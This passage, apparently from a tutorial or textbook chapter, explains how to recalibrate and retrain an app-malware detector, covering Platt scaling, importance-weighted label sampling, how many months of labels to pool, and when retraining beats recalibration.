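The detector is overconfident that the 3,000 apps it scores at 0.02 are benign. In fact, 7% of them are malicious, so it misses 210 malicious apps. Platt scaling on the other 400 apps, which are all correctly labelled, gives a = 1.04 and b = −0.42 and fits the two labelled groups exactly. But it also lowers the score of the 3,000 apps from 0.02 to 0.011, which makes the detector's worst error worse.

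The remedy is again importance weighting, but this time the company knows the weights. Suppose analysts label 300 of the 400 uncertain apps, chosen at random, and 100 of the other 3,000. Each labelled app then stands for 4/3 apps in the first group and 30 in the second. Among the 100, analysts would find about seven malicious apps rather than the two expected from their scores, which is enough to suggest a problem. As before, every app must have some chance of being labelled.

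Such weights correct for how the company chose its labels, but not for changes after it collected them.

### How often to refit, and when to retrain

Refitting on only the latest labels keeps the correction current, but a small sample makes it erratic. Pooling several months reduces the chance error, but the labels are then older on average. Suppose the company gets 50 random labels a month in a score range where about 80% of the apps are malware, and that this share falls by 2 percentage points a month. The table gives the typical error in the estimated share for the next month, in percentage points:

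| Months of labels pooled | Labels on time | Labels three months late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 13.2 |

Pooling two or three months of labels works best when labels arrive promptly. A three-month delay roughly doubles the error, and no amount of pooling makes up for it. These results assume a steady decline, and a new malware family that appears suddenly would make the older labels misleading much sooner. With so few labels, a company should also use a method that fits only one or two parameters, since isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit chance differences more easily.

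Whether to recalibrate or retrain depends mostly on how well the detector still ranks malware above benign apps. If it ranks them well, as Santillana's network did during the flood attack, a few labels can correct its probabilities. If it doesn't, recalibration can at best make its probabilities reflect how poorly it separates the two. A random sample of 400 apps, about 40 of them malicious, is easily enough to distinguish a ROC-AUC of 0.99 from 0.56, but not to detect a small decline.

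A retrained detector has new logits and needs a new temperature, so the company has to keep some of each month's labelled apps out of training to fit it. Some of these have to be chosen at random from the apps that the detector was confident about. Labels for such apps seem to help retraining least, because the detector is already right about most of them, so a company that judges labels only by how much they improve its F1 score will be tempted to stop collecting them.
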